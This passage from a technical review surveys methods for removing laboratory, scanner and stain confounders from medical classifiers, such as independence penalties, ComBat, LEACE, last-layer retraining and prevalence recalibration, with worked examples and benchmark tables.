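The penalty can also create a new dependence on the batch. In the worked example where 90% of cases are aligned, the biological signal x averages +0.4 in laboratory A and −0.4 in laboratory B because the laboratories received different tumours. The linear feature x − 0.4 × b has the same average in both, but it replaces the original shortcut with a weaker one in the opposite direction. A classifier using this feature is right on 54% of aligned cases and 82% of misaligned cases. Its accuracy on data like the training data is 57%, compared with 69% for x alone.

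Conditioning on the label avoids this by comparing breast tumours only with breast tumours and ovarian only with ovarian. Within each class, x has the same distribution in both laboratories, so weight on x incurs no penalty, while any weight on b does. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, use a separate group classifier for each class. They prove that if the embedding has the same distribution in both groups within each class, every classifier built on it has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. The lower bound on the errors then falls to zero, so a good classifier is possible but not guaranteed, since an embedding with no information also meets the condition.

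Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, tested conditioning with a network called CF-Net. One task was to predict sex from the brain scans of 674 adolescents. Puberty was the confounder, because the girls were further along. On 200 boys and 200 girls matched for puberty, the balanced accuracies were:

| Training | Balanced accuracy |
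| --- | --- |
| No penalty | 87.3% |
| Penalty across everyone | 83.3% |
| Penalty among girls only | 84.3% |
| Penalty among boys only | 88.5% |

The unconditioned penalty made results worse, as the theory predicts. Conditioning helped only with the right choice of class, and then by just 1.2 points. The gain was larger when CF-Net was used to detect HIV in brain scans, with age as the confounder and the penalty applied only among healthy people. Balanced accuracy on an age-matched subset rose from 68.4% to 74.2%. A new age predictor trained on the embedding failed almost completely, with a correlation of 0.12, against 0.95 for the ordinary network. Gradient reversal needs this kind of check with a newly trained predictor.

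Rebalancing solves the same problem by changing the data. Counting each misaligned tumour in the partly confounded table four times gives 80 in every cell, so φ is 0 and tumour type no longer predicts the laboratory. Features can then be fully independent of the laboratory without losing information about tumour type. Maggie Makar and colleagues combine such weights with a discrepancy penalty. But the misaligned cells still contain only 40 different tumours, which a large network can memorise.

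Neither the conditional penalty nor rebalancing works under complete confounding. If all breast tumours come from one tissue block, there are no breast tumours from another block to compare them with, so even a classifier that recognises only the block satisfies the conditional penalty. Rebalancing fails because it cannot increase the share of a combination of tumour type and block that has no samples.

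### The Müller and Berens benchmark

Müller and Berens compared these methods on three tasks, each with one confounder:

- telling handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with thin or thick strokes
- detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex
- detecting drusen, deposits under the retina, on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, with a digital filter that removes a narrow band of spatial frequencies

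Only the filter imitates a technical condition, because stroke thickness depends on handwriting and sex on the patient. In the training data, 95% of cases were aligned, so φ was about 0.9. The researchers tested the networks on the original test data, on balanced data and on data where only 5% of cases were aligned.

The table shows AUROC in percent on the reversed data. The number after the slash is leakage, measured as the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour probe that predicts the confounder from the features used for the label. Leakage is measured on the balanced data, where guessing would score 50.

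| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retina |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 88 / 80 | 46 / 85 | 74 / 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 / 84 | 84 / 67 | 90 / 80 |
| Gradient reversal | 96 / 59 | 64 / 69 | 93 / 76 |
| Gradient reversal + rebalancing | 96 / 55 | 72 / 61 | 92 / 65 |
| Distance correlation | 92 / 64 | 49 / 76 | 88 / 77 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 / 52 | 85 / 54 | 98 / 55 |
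| Mutual information | 98 / 48 | 85 / 52 | 97 / 53 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 97 / 52 | 84 / 50 | 97 / 54 |
| MMD | 91 / 72 | 49 / 82 | 82 / 88 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 / 98 | 77 / 60 | 93 / 96 |

Distance correlation with rebalancing did best overall. It beat rebalancing alone by one point on the digits and X-rays, and by eight on the retina, where rebalancing alone had a standard deviation of nine points across the five training runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from rebalancing. The penalty's clearest effect was on leakage. After rebalancing alone, the confounder was still easy to read from the features, as the device was in Bender and colleagues' balanced photoacoustic networks.

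Judging by its formula, distance correlation needed rebalancing because even the ideal embedding would otherwise incur a large penalty. If u held exactly the label and v exactly the confounder, D would equal φ, or 0.9 in this training data. After rebalancing, the same embedding has a penalty of zero. Mutual information also penalises the ideal embedding without rebalancing but did well anyway, so such a penalty does not always prevent good results. However, training with mutual information took 501 minutes on the digits and 52 on the X-rays, compared with three minutes on each for distance correlation with rebalancing.

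Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did poorly because kernel measures are sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler possibility is that matching the distributions of u and v does not make them independent. On the retinal scans with rebalancing, a probe predicted the confounder with 96% accuracy from either part, and the disease with 85% accuracy from u and 80% from v. These accuracies are roughly what we would expect if u and v were near-copies. The results are therefore weak evidence against using MMD to compare embeddings between batches.

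The benefit depended on the strength of the confounding. On the digits, no method gained much until more than 85% of cases were aligned, but at 98% the best methods gained 25 to 30 points. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at 90–93% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70–85%, but gradient reversal without rebalancing deteriorated above 90%, where few misaligned cases remain to separate the confounder from the disease.

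The networks were trained to remove a known confounder, and the reversed test used the same one. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on a new scanner with a different artefact.

### Mass spectra from new batches

In *BERNN*, Pelletier, Leclercq and colleagues (2024) tested independence penalties on technical batches. Their five datasets came from liquid chromatography mass spectrometry, which separates the molecules in a liquid sample before weighing them, and had between 3 and 78 batches. Some versions of BERNN used gradient reversal. Others used an inverse triplet loss, which pulls together the embeddings of samples from different batches and pushes apart those from the same batch.

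Pelletier and colleagues scored classification on held-out batches by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is φ between predictions and true labels. A BERNN network classified best on each dataset, but the best version varied between datasets. The version that classified best was not always the one that mixed the batches best, and some methods that removed batch differences thoroughly classified badly. They conclude that overcorrection removes biological variation. A low probe score for the batch is therefore a poor criterion for choosing λ.

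The test batches were only partly held out, because the first phase of training used their spectra and batch labels, though not their diagnoses. The results apply to a laboratory that can retrain the network on its own unlabelled spectra. They are weaker evidence of how a finished classifier would perform on an unfamiliar instrument.

### When penalising the stain backfires

Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI*, studied glomeruli, the filtering units of the kidney. They collected 9,674 image patches from three centres and trained networks to recognise a type of damage caused by lupus. The slides had four different stains, which a network could identify almost perfectly. A second classifier on the shared embedding predicted the stain, and the training loss was

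total = μ₁ × lesion loss + μ₂ × stain loss

A positive μ₂ rewards the network for recognising the stain, and a negative one penalises it. Changing μ₂ made no significant difference to lesion accuracy, so the networks did not seem to rely on the stain. But strongly negative values pushed stain accuracy below chance and raised the uncertainty of the lesion predictions from about 0.06 to 0.5. This uncertainty is the variation across 50 predictions made with random parts of the network switched off.

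The form of the loss can explain the harm. In gradient reversal, the batch classifier keeps learning to give the right answer. Here, the stain loss has the same negative weight for the stain classifier as for the encoder, so both learn to make the classifier's answers wrong. The stain loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the correct stain has a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 when the probability is 0.0001, so the total loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confidently wrong. To reliably give the correct stain such a low probability, the network must still recognise it.

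Daouk and colleagues then replaced the stain loss with the entropy of the predicted stain probabilities:

H = −Σ pₖ × ln pₖ

Training to raise H pushes the four probabilities towards 25% each. At that point H reaches its maximum, ln 4 = 1.39, and its gradient is zero, so the term no longer affects training. The term does not need stain labels. It kept stain predictions at chance and uncertainty at about 0.06, with lesion accuracy unchanged.

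The entropy penalty helped only by avoiding the damage, since there was no shortcut to remove. The experiment also does not show that the stain information disappeared from the embedding. A stain classifier can give four equal probabilities by ignoring its input, and this one was already at chance when μ₂ was zero and it was untrained. A fresh probe of the embedding would settle the question, but Daouk and colleagues do not report one.

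### Matching different images of the same tissue

Confounding is much less of a problem when the same sample is measured on several instruments. Any difference between two scans of one slide must come from the scanners, whatever the diagnosis, so training can remove it without balancing the classes. Brain researchers can similarly use people scanned on several machines within a short time, whom Hu and colleagues call "traveling subjects".

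If the penalty is only the distance between the two embeddings of the same tissue, a network can reduce it to zero by giving every image the same embedding. A contrastive loss prevents this by also keeping the embeddings of different pieces of tissue apart. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) applies such a loss to pathology encoders in a method called SPECTRA. The training images show 46 types of human tissue, stained with 13 protocols and imaged on seven scanners. Software aligned the images so that each of 16,278 small tiles has a counterpart in all 91 combinations of protocol and scanner.

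For a tile under one combination of stain and scanner, the network must pick out its counterpart among 900 tiles under another. Leaving out some extra weights, the loss is

loss = −ln( e^(s/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ) )

Here s is the cosine similarity to the counterpart, the sum covers all 900 candidates, and τ is 0.07. If there were two candidates, with similarities of 0.9 for the counterpart and 0.8 for the other tile, the loss would be 0.21. The loss approaches zero when the counterpart is far more similar than any other candidate. All the candidates share one stain and scanner, so recognising the stain or scanner does not help to find the counterpart.

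Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, had reported similar gains in July. They did not disclose their training objective or data, so it is unclear whether they used matched tissue. The two studies had five encoders in common. The table gives the Robustness Index from PathoROB, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity on a benchmark called HEST, and, for November, the average AUROC on 38 slide classification tasks:

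| Encoder | Robustness, July | Gene activity, July | Robustness, November | Gene activity, November | Slide AUROC, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 0.375 → 0.394 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.375 → 0.391 | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 0.395 → 0.417 | 0.759 → 0.908 | 0.395 → 0.412 | 0.664 → 0.690 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 0.403 → 0.414 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.403 → 0.409 | 0.679 → 0.688 |
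| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 0.415 → 0.429 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 0.415 → 0.423 | 0.673 → 0.690 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 0.414 → 0.429 | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.414 → 0.424 | 0.675 → 0.698 |

Across all ten encoders in the July study, fine-tuning raised the average Robustness Index from 0.72 to 0.87 and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks from 54.9 to 56.6. The weakest encoder, Phikon, reached only 0.63 on the Robustness Index. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph node images clustered partly by hospital and not at all by whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards they clustered largely by whether it contained cancer and not by hospital, although none of the five hospitals had contributed training data.

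Robustness improved much more than performance on other tasks. The November robustness gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same robustness index to choose which checkpoint to keep. They did not use the other benchmarks to make that choice, so the smaller gains on those benchmarks are better evidence that fine-tuning preserved useful biological information. In a separate test on scanners and stains left out of training, the share of tiles matched correctly across scanners rose from 75–98%, depending on the encoder, to over 99%. Across stains, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%.

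Four of the seven encoders in the November study became less well calibrated on average, meaning their predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies less closely. On one set of tumour images from the Cancer Genome Atlas, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. In the Atlas, each code for a contributing site belongs to a single cancer type, so accuracy may have fallen because the encoders stopped using site as a shortcut, but they may also have lost real biological information. Different stains are applied to neighbouring slices of tissue, which do not contain exactly the same cells, so forcing their embeddings to match may erase real differences.

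Neither study tested diagnoses directly in a new hospital. This gap is common. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues found independent external validation in only 173 of 705 studies of adapted medical models (*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, 2026).

The tumour spectra from Bremen and Trier could support a similar penalty, since both laboratories measured the same four tissue blocks. Training could pull together the embeddings of spectra that the two laboratories measured from the same patient's tissue, and push apart those from different patients. This would discourage the network from using differences between the laboratories, but traces of how the blocks were prepared would remain.

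## Correcting the data, the embedding or the trained classifier

An independence penalty requires training the network, but many laboratories use an encoder or classifier that someone else trained. They can still correct the measurements before passing them to the network, the embedding before passing it to the last layer, or the final score.

### Shifting and rescaling each batch

ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic introduced in 2007 for measurements of gene activity, assumes that a batch shifts each feature and stretches its spread. For one feature, such as the height of a peak, the model is

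y = α + Xβ + γ + δ × ε

Here α is the overall average, Xβ is the effect of known properties of the sample, such as the patient's age, and ε is the remaining variation between samples. The shift γ and the scale δ are the same for every sample in a batch. ComBat estimates these numbers and removes the batch's part:

corrected y = α + Xβ + (y − α − Xβ − γ) / δ

Suppose a peak has an average height of 60 in laboratory A, with a standard deviation of 7, and 40 in laboratory B, with a standard deviation of 1. With equally many spectra from each and no known properties to include, α is 50 and the pooled standard deviation is √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5. Laboratory A has γ = 10 and δ = 7/5 = 1.4, and laboratory B has γ = −10 and δ = 1/5 = 0.2. A height of 67 in laboratory A becomes 50 + 7/1.4 = 55, and a height of 41 in laboratory B becomes 50 + 1/0.2 = 55. The corrected heights are equal because both original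 heights were one standard deviation above their laboratory's average.

In a small batch, the estimates of γ and δ are noisy. ComBat therefore pulls each feature's estimates towards the average over all features in that batch. If most peaks in a batch of five spectra are about 10 too high and one appears to be 30 too high, ComBat lowers that peak by between 10 and 30.

### Erased and invented class differences

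Harmonisation can remove real differences between classes when batch and label are confounded. Suppose a tumour protein has a height of 1 in every breast tumour and 0 in every ovarian tumour, and the laboratories measure it identically. In the partly confounded table, its average is 0.8 in laboratory A and 0.2 in laboratory B, because A received more breast tumours. A correction that ignores the labels removes this gap as a batch effect by subtracting 0.3 in A and adding 0.3 in B. The average difference between the classes falls from 1 to 0.64, and breast tumours now have a height of 0.7 in A and 1.3 in B. Under complete confounding, the correction sets every tumour to 0.5, which removes the class difference entirely.

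Metodiev, Dexter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Batch Correction Methods for Large-Scale Mass Spectrometry Imaging of Heterogeneous Tissues* that this problem can arise when some slides hold samples from only one biological condition. In the Bremen and Trier study, harmonising the four tissue blocks in this way would have erased the difference between breast and ovarian cancer, while harmonising the two laboratories would have kept it.

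Including the label in X prevents the erasure when confounding is partial, because ComBat then compares breast tumours with breast tumours. Including the label cannot help when confounding is complete.

Including the label can also create class differences. Suppose ComBat estimates an average of 10 for healthy people and 12 for patients, and one scanner has γ = 0 and δ = 2. A patient and a healthy person both measure 11 on this scanner. The healthy person's value becomes 10 + 1/2 = 10.5, and the patient's becomes 12 − 1/2 = 11.5. The two identical measurements now differ because ComBat used the diagnoses. Even if the gap of 2 between the averages was only noise, the corrected data contain a trace of the label, and a classifier can combine such traces across hundreds of features.

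Saqib and Horovitz (2024), in *Harmonization for Parkinson’s Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification*, saw how large this effect can be. They had brain measurements from 216 people with Parkinson's disease and 156 healthy people, scanned on 11 scanners, and kept 71 scans for testing. The pipelines that did best in validation had these test scores:

| Use of ComBat | Test AUROC |
| --- | --- |
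| Fitted on training scans, diagnosis included | 0.902 |
| Fitted on all scans, diagnosis left out | 0.550 |
| Fitted on training scans, diagnosis left out | 0.500 |
| None | 0.438 |

The score of 0.902 is meaningless for a diagnostic test. ComBat estimated its parameters from the training scans alone, but it needed the person's diagnosis to correct a test scan, and the classifier was supposed to predict that diagnosis. With only 71 test scans, guessing could easily have produced any of the other three scores.

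The pipeline that scored 0.550 had a milder leak, because it used the test scans to estimate each scanner's shift and scale. A hospital cannot do this for the first patient on a new machine. Even with enough patients, the estimated shift depends partly on how many of them are ill. Saqib and Horovitz included only scanners with at least ten patients and ten healthy people, because results varied widely with fewer. They also note that their method cannot handle a scanner missing from the training data.

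### Matching whole distributions

ComBat corrects one feature at a time, with a straight-line formula. Shaham and colleagues instead trained a network to move all the measurements from one batch until their joint distribution matched that of another. The loss was the maximum mean discrepancy between the two batches. The network computes

corrected x = x + δ(x)

where δ(x) is the output of a few small layers that start close to zero. Training therefore begins with almost no correction and adds only what reduces the discrepancy.

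The team tested this on their two-day blood measurements, which gave four pairs of samples, and on retinal cells from mice. The table gives the distance between batches:

| Correction | Blood cells, four pairs | Retinal cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.56–0.70 | 0.43 |
| Matching each feature's mean and variance | 0.25–0.30 | 0.25 |
| Deleting the principal components most linked to batch | 0.37–0.44 | 0.21 |
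| ComBat | not tested | 0.15 |
| Network | 0.17–0.27 | 0.12 |
| Two random draws from one batch | 0.12–0.13 | 0.11 |

This comparison favours the network because the researchers scored it on the same distance it was trained to reduce. A small distance also does not guarantee a correct result. If half the tumours lie at +2 and half at −2, a map that swaps the two groups matches the target as well as one that leaves them alone. Shaham and colleagues found a similar error when they removed the "x +" from the network. For one patient, the distance rose only from 0.17 to 0.18, but the network moved a type of immune cell to the wrong place.

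Matching also assumes that both batches contain the same mix of samples. If laboratory A has 80 breast and 20 ovarian tumours and laboratory B has 20 breast and 80 ovarian, a network that makes B's data look like A's would have to move 60 ovarian tumours to where the breast tumours lie. Shaham and colleagues suggest sampling the batches so that the proportions agree, which requires knowing each tumour's type.

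They also propose measuring the same reference blood sample in every run. The map that aligns the reference between runs can also correct the patients' samples. They tested this by calibrating one patient's cells through the other patient's, in three steps. This reduced the distance from 0.69 to 0.29, while direct calibration reduced it to 0.27.

### Quality-control standards and mass spectrometry images

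Tissue sections make poor reference samples for imaging mass spectrometry, because even neighbouring slices differ. The gelatin spots with a known dose of a drug that Huang and colleagues developed are more uniform. In a second experiment, they placed six spots around a tissue section on each of 18 slides and measured six slides a day. The tissue came from chicken hearts, chicken livers and goat livers. The variation of the drug signal across the three days, as a share of its mean, was:

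| Correction | Variation |
| --- | --- |
| None | 52% |
| Total ion count | 51% |
| ComBat | 48% |
| WaveICA | 37% |
| NormAE | 24% |
| Isotope-labelled copy of the drug | 14% |

WaveICA removes slow changes over the order of measurement. NormAE is a neural network that compresses and rebuilds each spectrum while a second network is trained to recognise the batch. ComBat probably did so badly because three slides on the first day had very weak signals, perhaps from a faulty matrix sprayer. If each day was one batch, ComBat could not correct the three weak slides without changing that day's other three in the same way.

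The spots did not always vary with the tissue next to them. The tissue spectra looked normal on the three slides with weak spots, but differed from the rest on three other slides. Scaling the tissue by the spots could therefore have made some slides worse. Dividing by the total ion count barely reduced the variation in the spots, but it brought the median variation of tissue peaks below 20%, and adding NormAE brought it below 10%.

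Low variation can also mean that a method has erased biology. Metodiev and colleagues compared corrections pixel by pixel on ten slides measured over about ten days. Each slide held a section of the same pellet of breast cancer cells and a section of the same human tumour grown in mice. NormAE removed all visible structure from the tumour. WaveICA left the second and third slides clearly different, probably because it removes slow drift and the change between them was too abrupt. ComBat and SERRF, which learns its correction from a control sample, both aligned the slides and kept the tissue structure, but SERRF also moved the average intensities of all peaks to roughly the same value.

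In the same study, dividing by the total ion count worked poorly, and the common normalisations sometimes made the separation between slides more obvious. This happened because molecules responded differently. Glutamine was stable throughout, but on the ninth slide succinic acid was unusually weak and one lipid unusually strong, so no single scaling factor per spectrum could correct both. Metodiev and colleagues suggest that Huang and colleagues missed such effects because they compared average spectra from very different organs.

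Sparre and Jensen compared four methods on 541 tissue cores from 128 people, mostly with kidney tumours, in 26 batches. They averaged seven measures, each from 0 to 1, of which three measured how well the batches mixed and four how well the known diagnoses stayed grouped. ComBat and CCA raised the average from 0.62 to 0.74, which the paper reports as a 19.4% improvement. ComBat mixed the batches best, scoring 0.67, and Harmony preserved the diagnoses best, scoring 0.84. ComBat mainly changed peaks below m/z 1000 and above m/z 2500. The tumour study used m/z 800 to 2000, so most of its peaks may have been among the more stable ones.

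ComBat has a practical advantage over the other three methods in that comparison because it returns a corrected intensity for every m/z value. The others work on compressed data, which makes it hard to trace a classification back to a molecule. Biology was partly nested within the 26 batches, as Sparre and Jensen acknowledge, so perfect mixing would have been the wrong goal. None of these three studies tested whether correction helps a tumour classifier on a held-out batch.

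### Deleting batch directions from an embedding

When the encoder is fixed, one can correct its output. Iterative null-space projection, from *Null It Out* (2020), starts with a linear probe that predicts the batch from the embedding z. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the corrected embedding is

z′ = z − (w · z) × w

For w = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (2, 1), the probe's score w · z is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2w leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Doing the same for every embedding makes all their scores 0, so this probe can no longer separate the batches. Several directions may each carry part of the batch information, so a new probe can often still separate them. The method therefore repeats these steps until no linear probe does better than chance.

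Confounding can make this procedure delete the signal. If an embedding contains only x and b from the worked example, where 90% of cases are aligned, the first probe uses b and the projection deletes it. But x still identifies the laboratory in 65% of cases, because laboratory A received more breast tumours, so the second round deletes x too, which leaves nothing in the embedding.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) does the job in one step. As *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) writes it for a single property,

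r(z) = z − σ × (σᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)) / (σᵀ Σ⁻¹ σ)

Here μ is the average embedding, Σ is its covariance matrix, and σ is the covariance of each feature with the property to erase. After the correction, no linear predictor of that property has a lower squared error than a constant guess. Of all linear corrections that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least. In the worked example, σ is (0.4, 1) and the result is (x − 0.4 × b, 0), which is the overcorrected feature from the discussion of independence penalties. If the data used to compute the correction have the same class mix in both laboratories, σ is (0, 1), so LEACE deletes b and leaves x unchanged.

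Both methods remove only information that a linear classifier can use. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 in laboratory A and +3 or −3 in laboratory B, with both signs equally common. Its average is 0 in both laboratories, so its covariance with the laboratory is 0 and LEACE leaves it unchanged. But its square is always 1 in laboratory A and 9 in laboratory B, which identifies the laboratory every time. *MANCE* (2026) therefore adds a step that removes directions in which the spread differs between groups. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which erases the person's identity from recordings of brain activity, reports the accuracy of a nonlinear probe alongside the linear guarantee.

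Later layers can undo a correction made early in the network. At an early point in its network, the astronomy study erased a measure of how extended an object looks. One sub-layer later, a linear probe could read the property almost as well as before, because the network had rebuilt it from information that the erasure missed. If only a linear last layer follows the correction, the network cannot rebuild what was erased, and the logits have no correlation with the batch.

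This guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the correction, as *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) points out for LEACE. A new scanner may differ from the others in a direction that the correction did not remove. Erasing the differences between k batches also removes up to k − 1 dimensions, which may carry biological information, as they did in Rahbar's MRI segmentation network.

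### Retraining the last layer

A less destructive option is to leave the embedding unchanged and reweight its features in the classifier. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network as usual, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the label. With the embedding (x, b) and balanced data, the new layer would give b a weight of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and so use only x.

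The method works only if the embedding contains the signal. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the class. It classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise birds but still relied on the background. It started with an advantage, because it had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

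Networks without pretraining also kept much of the signal. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a simple digit, which served as the shortcut, above a harder picture. They could recover the picture's feature well unless the digit always matched the label and the picture's feature was much more complex than the digit, as when the pictures showed cars and trucks. The first condition holds when each tissue block contains one tumour type, because the block then always matches the label. The second may hold when the baseline is easy to read and the protein differences are subtle.

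On the standard benchmarks, where the shortcut was strong but imperfect, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% for bird classification and from 46.9% to 88.3% for hair colour. The new layer has to be trained on held-out data, because reusing the training data worked considerably worse. In the partly confounded table, those held-out data would have to be drawn from only 40 misaligned tumours.

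The results on medical images are harder to interpret. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to the skin images in which coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions. They digitally added patches to some malignant images to fill the missing group:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
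| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 96% |
| Benign, no patch | 94% | 78% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64% | 86% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65% | 99% |

Before retraining, adding a patch made no difference to accuracy on malignant images. Much of the gain on these images therefore probably came from balancing the classes. The original training set had more than seven times as many benign images as malignant ones, while the retraining set had equal numbers. The 99% is also suspect because only the malignant images in the retraining set had digitally added patches, so the new layer may have learned to recognise the editing. Le and colleagues found from activation maps that the retrained classifier still responded to patches, partly through units that also respond to lesions.

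If the last embedding has lost some of the signal, earlier layers may still have it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrain on selected features from all layers and report higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. This could be risky with instrument artefacts, since the early layers of the photoacoustic networks carried more information about the device than about the disease.

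### Calibrating every group to the same prevalence

The best training rule in the worked example adds 2.20 to the log-odds in laboratory A because 90% of the tumours there are breast tumours. Kina and Petersen build a correction on this observation in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026). Ordinary training tends to calibrate a classifier within every group that it can recognise, so that about 80% of the patients with a score of 0.8 in each group are ill. The average score in each group must then equal its prevalence, the share of people in the group who are ill. If the training data link the group to the disease, a calibrated classifier has to give higher scores on average to one group than to the other. On balanced data, its scores are then too high in the first group and too low in the second.

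The remedy is to convert all scores to a common prevalence π*. For a score r from a group with prevalence π, the formula is

r′ = (π*/π) × r / ((π*/π) × r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) × (1 − r))

Suppose 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are ill, and π* is 0.5. A score of 0.6 in the first group becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33, and a score of 0.4 in the second becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67, which reverses the ranking of the two patients. On the log-odds scale, the formula subtracts the group's own log-odds of disease and adds those of π*. In the worked example, this subtracts 2.20 from every score in laboratory A and adds 2.20 to every score in laboratory B, leaving exactly x.

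Kina and Petersen tested the idea on chest X-rays, using a classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The shortcut was a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so it was a visible object rather than an instrument artefact. A drain appeared in 75% of the training images with pneumothorax and 25% of those without. For the larger public dataset, they took most of the drain labels from another network and discarded its uncertain predictions. This left 2,307 X-rays for training, 577 for validation and 100 for testing.

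They fitted a separate calibration curve for each group on the validation data, weighting the images so that ill and healthy people counted equally. They then measured an aligned AUROC on ill people with a drain and healthy people without one, and a misaligned AUROC on ill people without a drain and healthy people with one.

| Network | Correction | Aligned AUROC | Misaligned AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
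| DenseNet | None | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet | Last layer retrained | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| DenseNet | Recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | None | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedSigLIP | Last layer retrained | 0.731 | 0.630 |
| MedSigLIP | Recalibrated | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | None | 0.898 | 0.642 |
| MedImageInsight | Last layer retrained | 0.747 | 0.689 |
| MedImageInsight | Recalibrated | 0.730 | 0.893 |

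The uncorrected DenseNet usually ranked a healthy person with a drain above an ill person without one, so its misaligned score was 0.23. Recalibration raised the score to 0.73 without changing the network. Because a rising calibration curve keeps patients within a group in the same order, the network must already have ranked them partly by disease. Kina and Petersen conclude that the final classification step limited performance more than the embedding did. Recalibration may have beaten last-layer retraining because a calibration curve has only a few parameters to learn from the scarce misaligned cases.

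For the two pretrained encoders, misaligned AUROC ended up well above aligned AUROC. The correction seems to have pushed the scores of people with drains too low. There were only 100 test images, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. On a second dataset, where the uncorrected network had a misaligned AUROC of 0.496, recalibration again did best overall.

The researchers also tried training with a penalty on differences between the groups' average scores within each class. This gave the best balance between the two AUROCs for MedImageInsight, at 0.773 and 0.890. Recalibrating a network trained with this penalty made the balance slightly worse, and they could not explain why.

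Recalibration requires knowing which group each new patient belongs to. The file usually records the instrument, but a new instrument has no calibration curve. The method also fails under complete confounding, where π is 0 or 1 and the formula divides by zero. It removes only the effect of each group's prevalence, so the scores will still be wrong if an instrument also changes how the disease looks.

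### Switching off artefact units

A sparse autoencoder can help when the same units of an embedding respond to both artefact and signal. This small network expands the embedding into a much larger set of units, then rebuilds the embedding from them. Its training loss penalises both the rebuilding error and the total activity of the units, so only a few are active for any one input. Ideally, each unit then responds to one recognisable feature.

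Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) used this in ProtoMIL, a pathology classifier described in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*. Their autoencoder expanded embeddings of 512 values into 2,048 units, of which only 74 were ever active across 7.7 million image patches. To interpret each unit, the team and a pathologist looked at the ten patches that activated it most. Five units responded to artefacts. On a prostate cancer dataset, three of the ten units that contributed most to the classifications had no diagnostic meaning and responded to blur or tissue borders.

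Sun and colleagues set the unwanted units to zero and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose from 0.907 to 0.926 on lymph node slides and stayed at 0.916 on prostate slides, while AUROC fell by 0.005 and 0.006. The classifier did not need the artefacts to do well on these data, but they did not test it on slides from an outside laboratory. They also report that the units were robust to differences in staining, which is usually an advantage but suggests that a staining shortcut would not appear as a unit that someone could set to zero.

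A person does not have to inspect the units if some images have labels for the artefact. At the ESANN conference in April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented a method that correlates every unit's activity with the presence of the shortcut. It sets the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, rebuilds the embedding and passes it to the unchanged classifier. The worst-group accuracies, with 25 or 200 labelled images from each of the four groups, were:

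| Data and network | No correction | Units off, 25 / 200 | Last layer retrained, 25 / 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% / 74.8% | 20.6% / 73.0% |
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% / 58.9% | 47.0% / 66.1% |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% / 83.6% | 78.4% / 83.4% |
| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% / 50.3% | 58.4% / 57.0% |

The advantage of switching off units was largest when labels were scarce and the network was ResNet50. On the older AlexNet, last-layer retraining did better in three of the four comparisons. Ahsan and colleagues attribute the steady result on skin images to units that clearly encode the coloured patch, so the method depends on the autoencoder finding such units.

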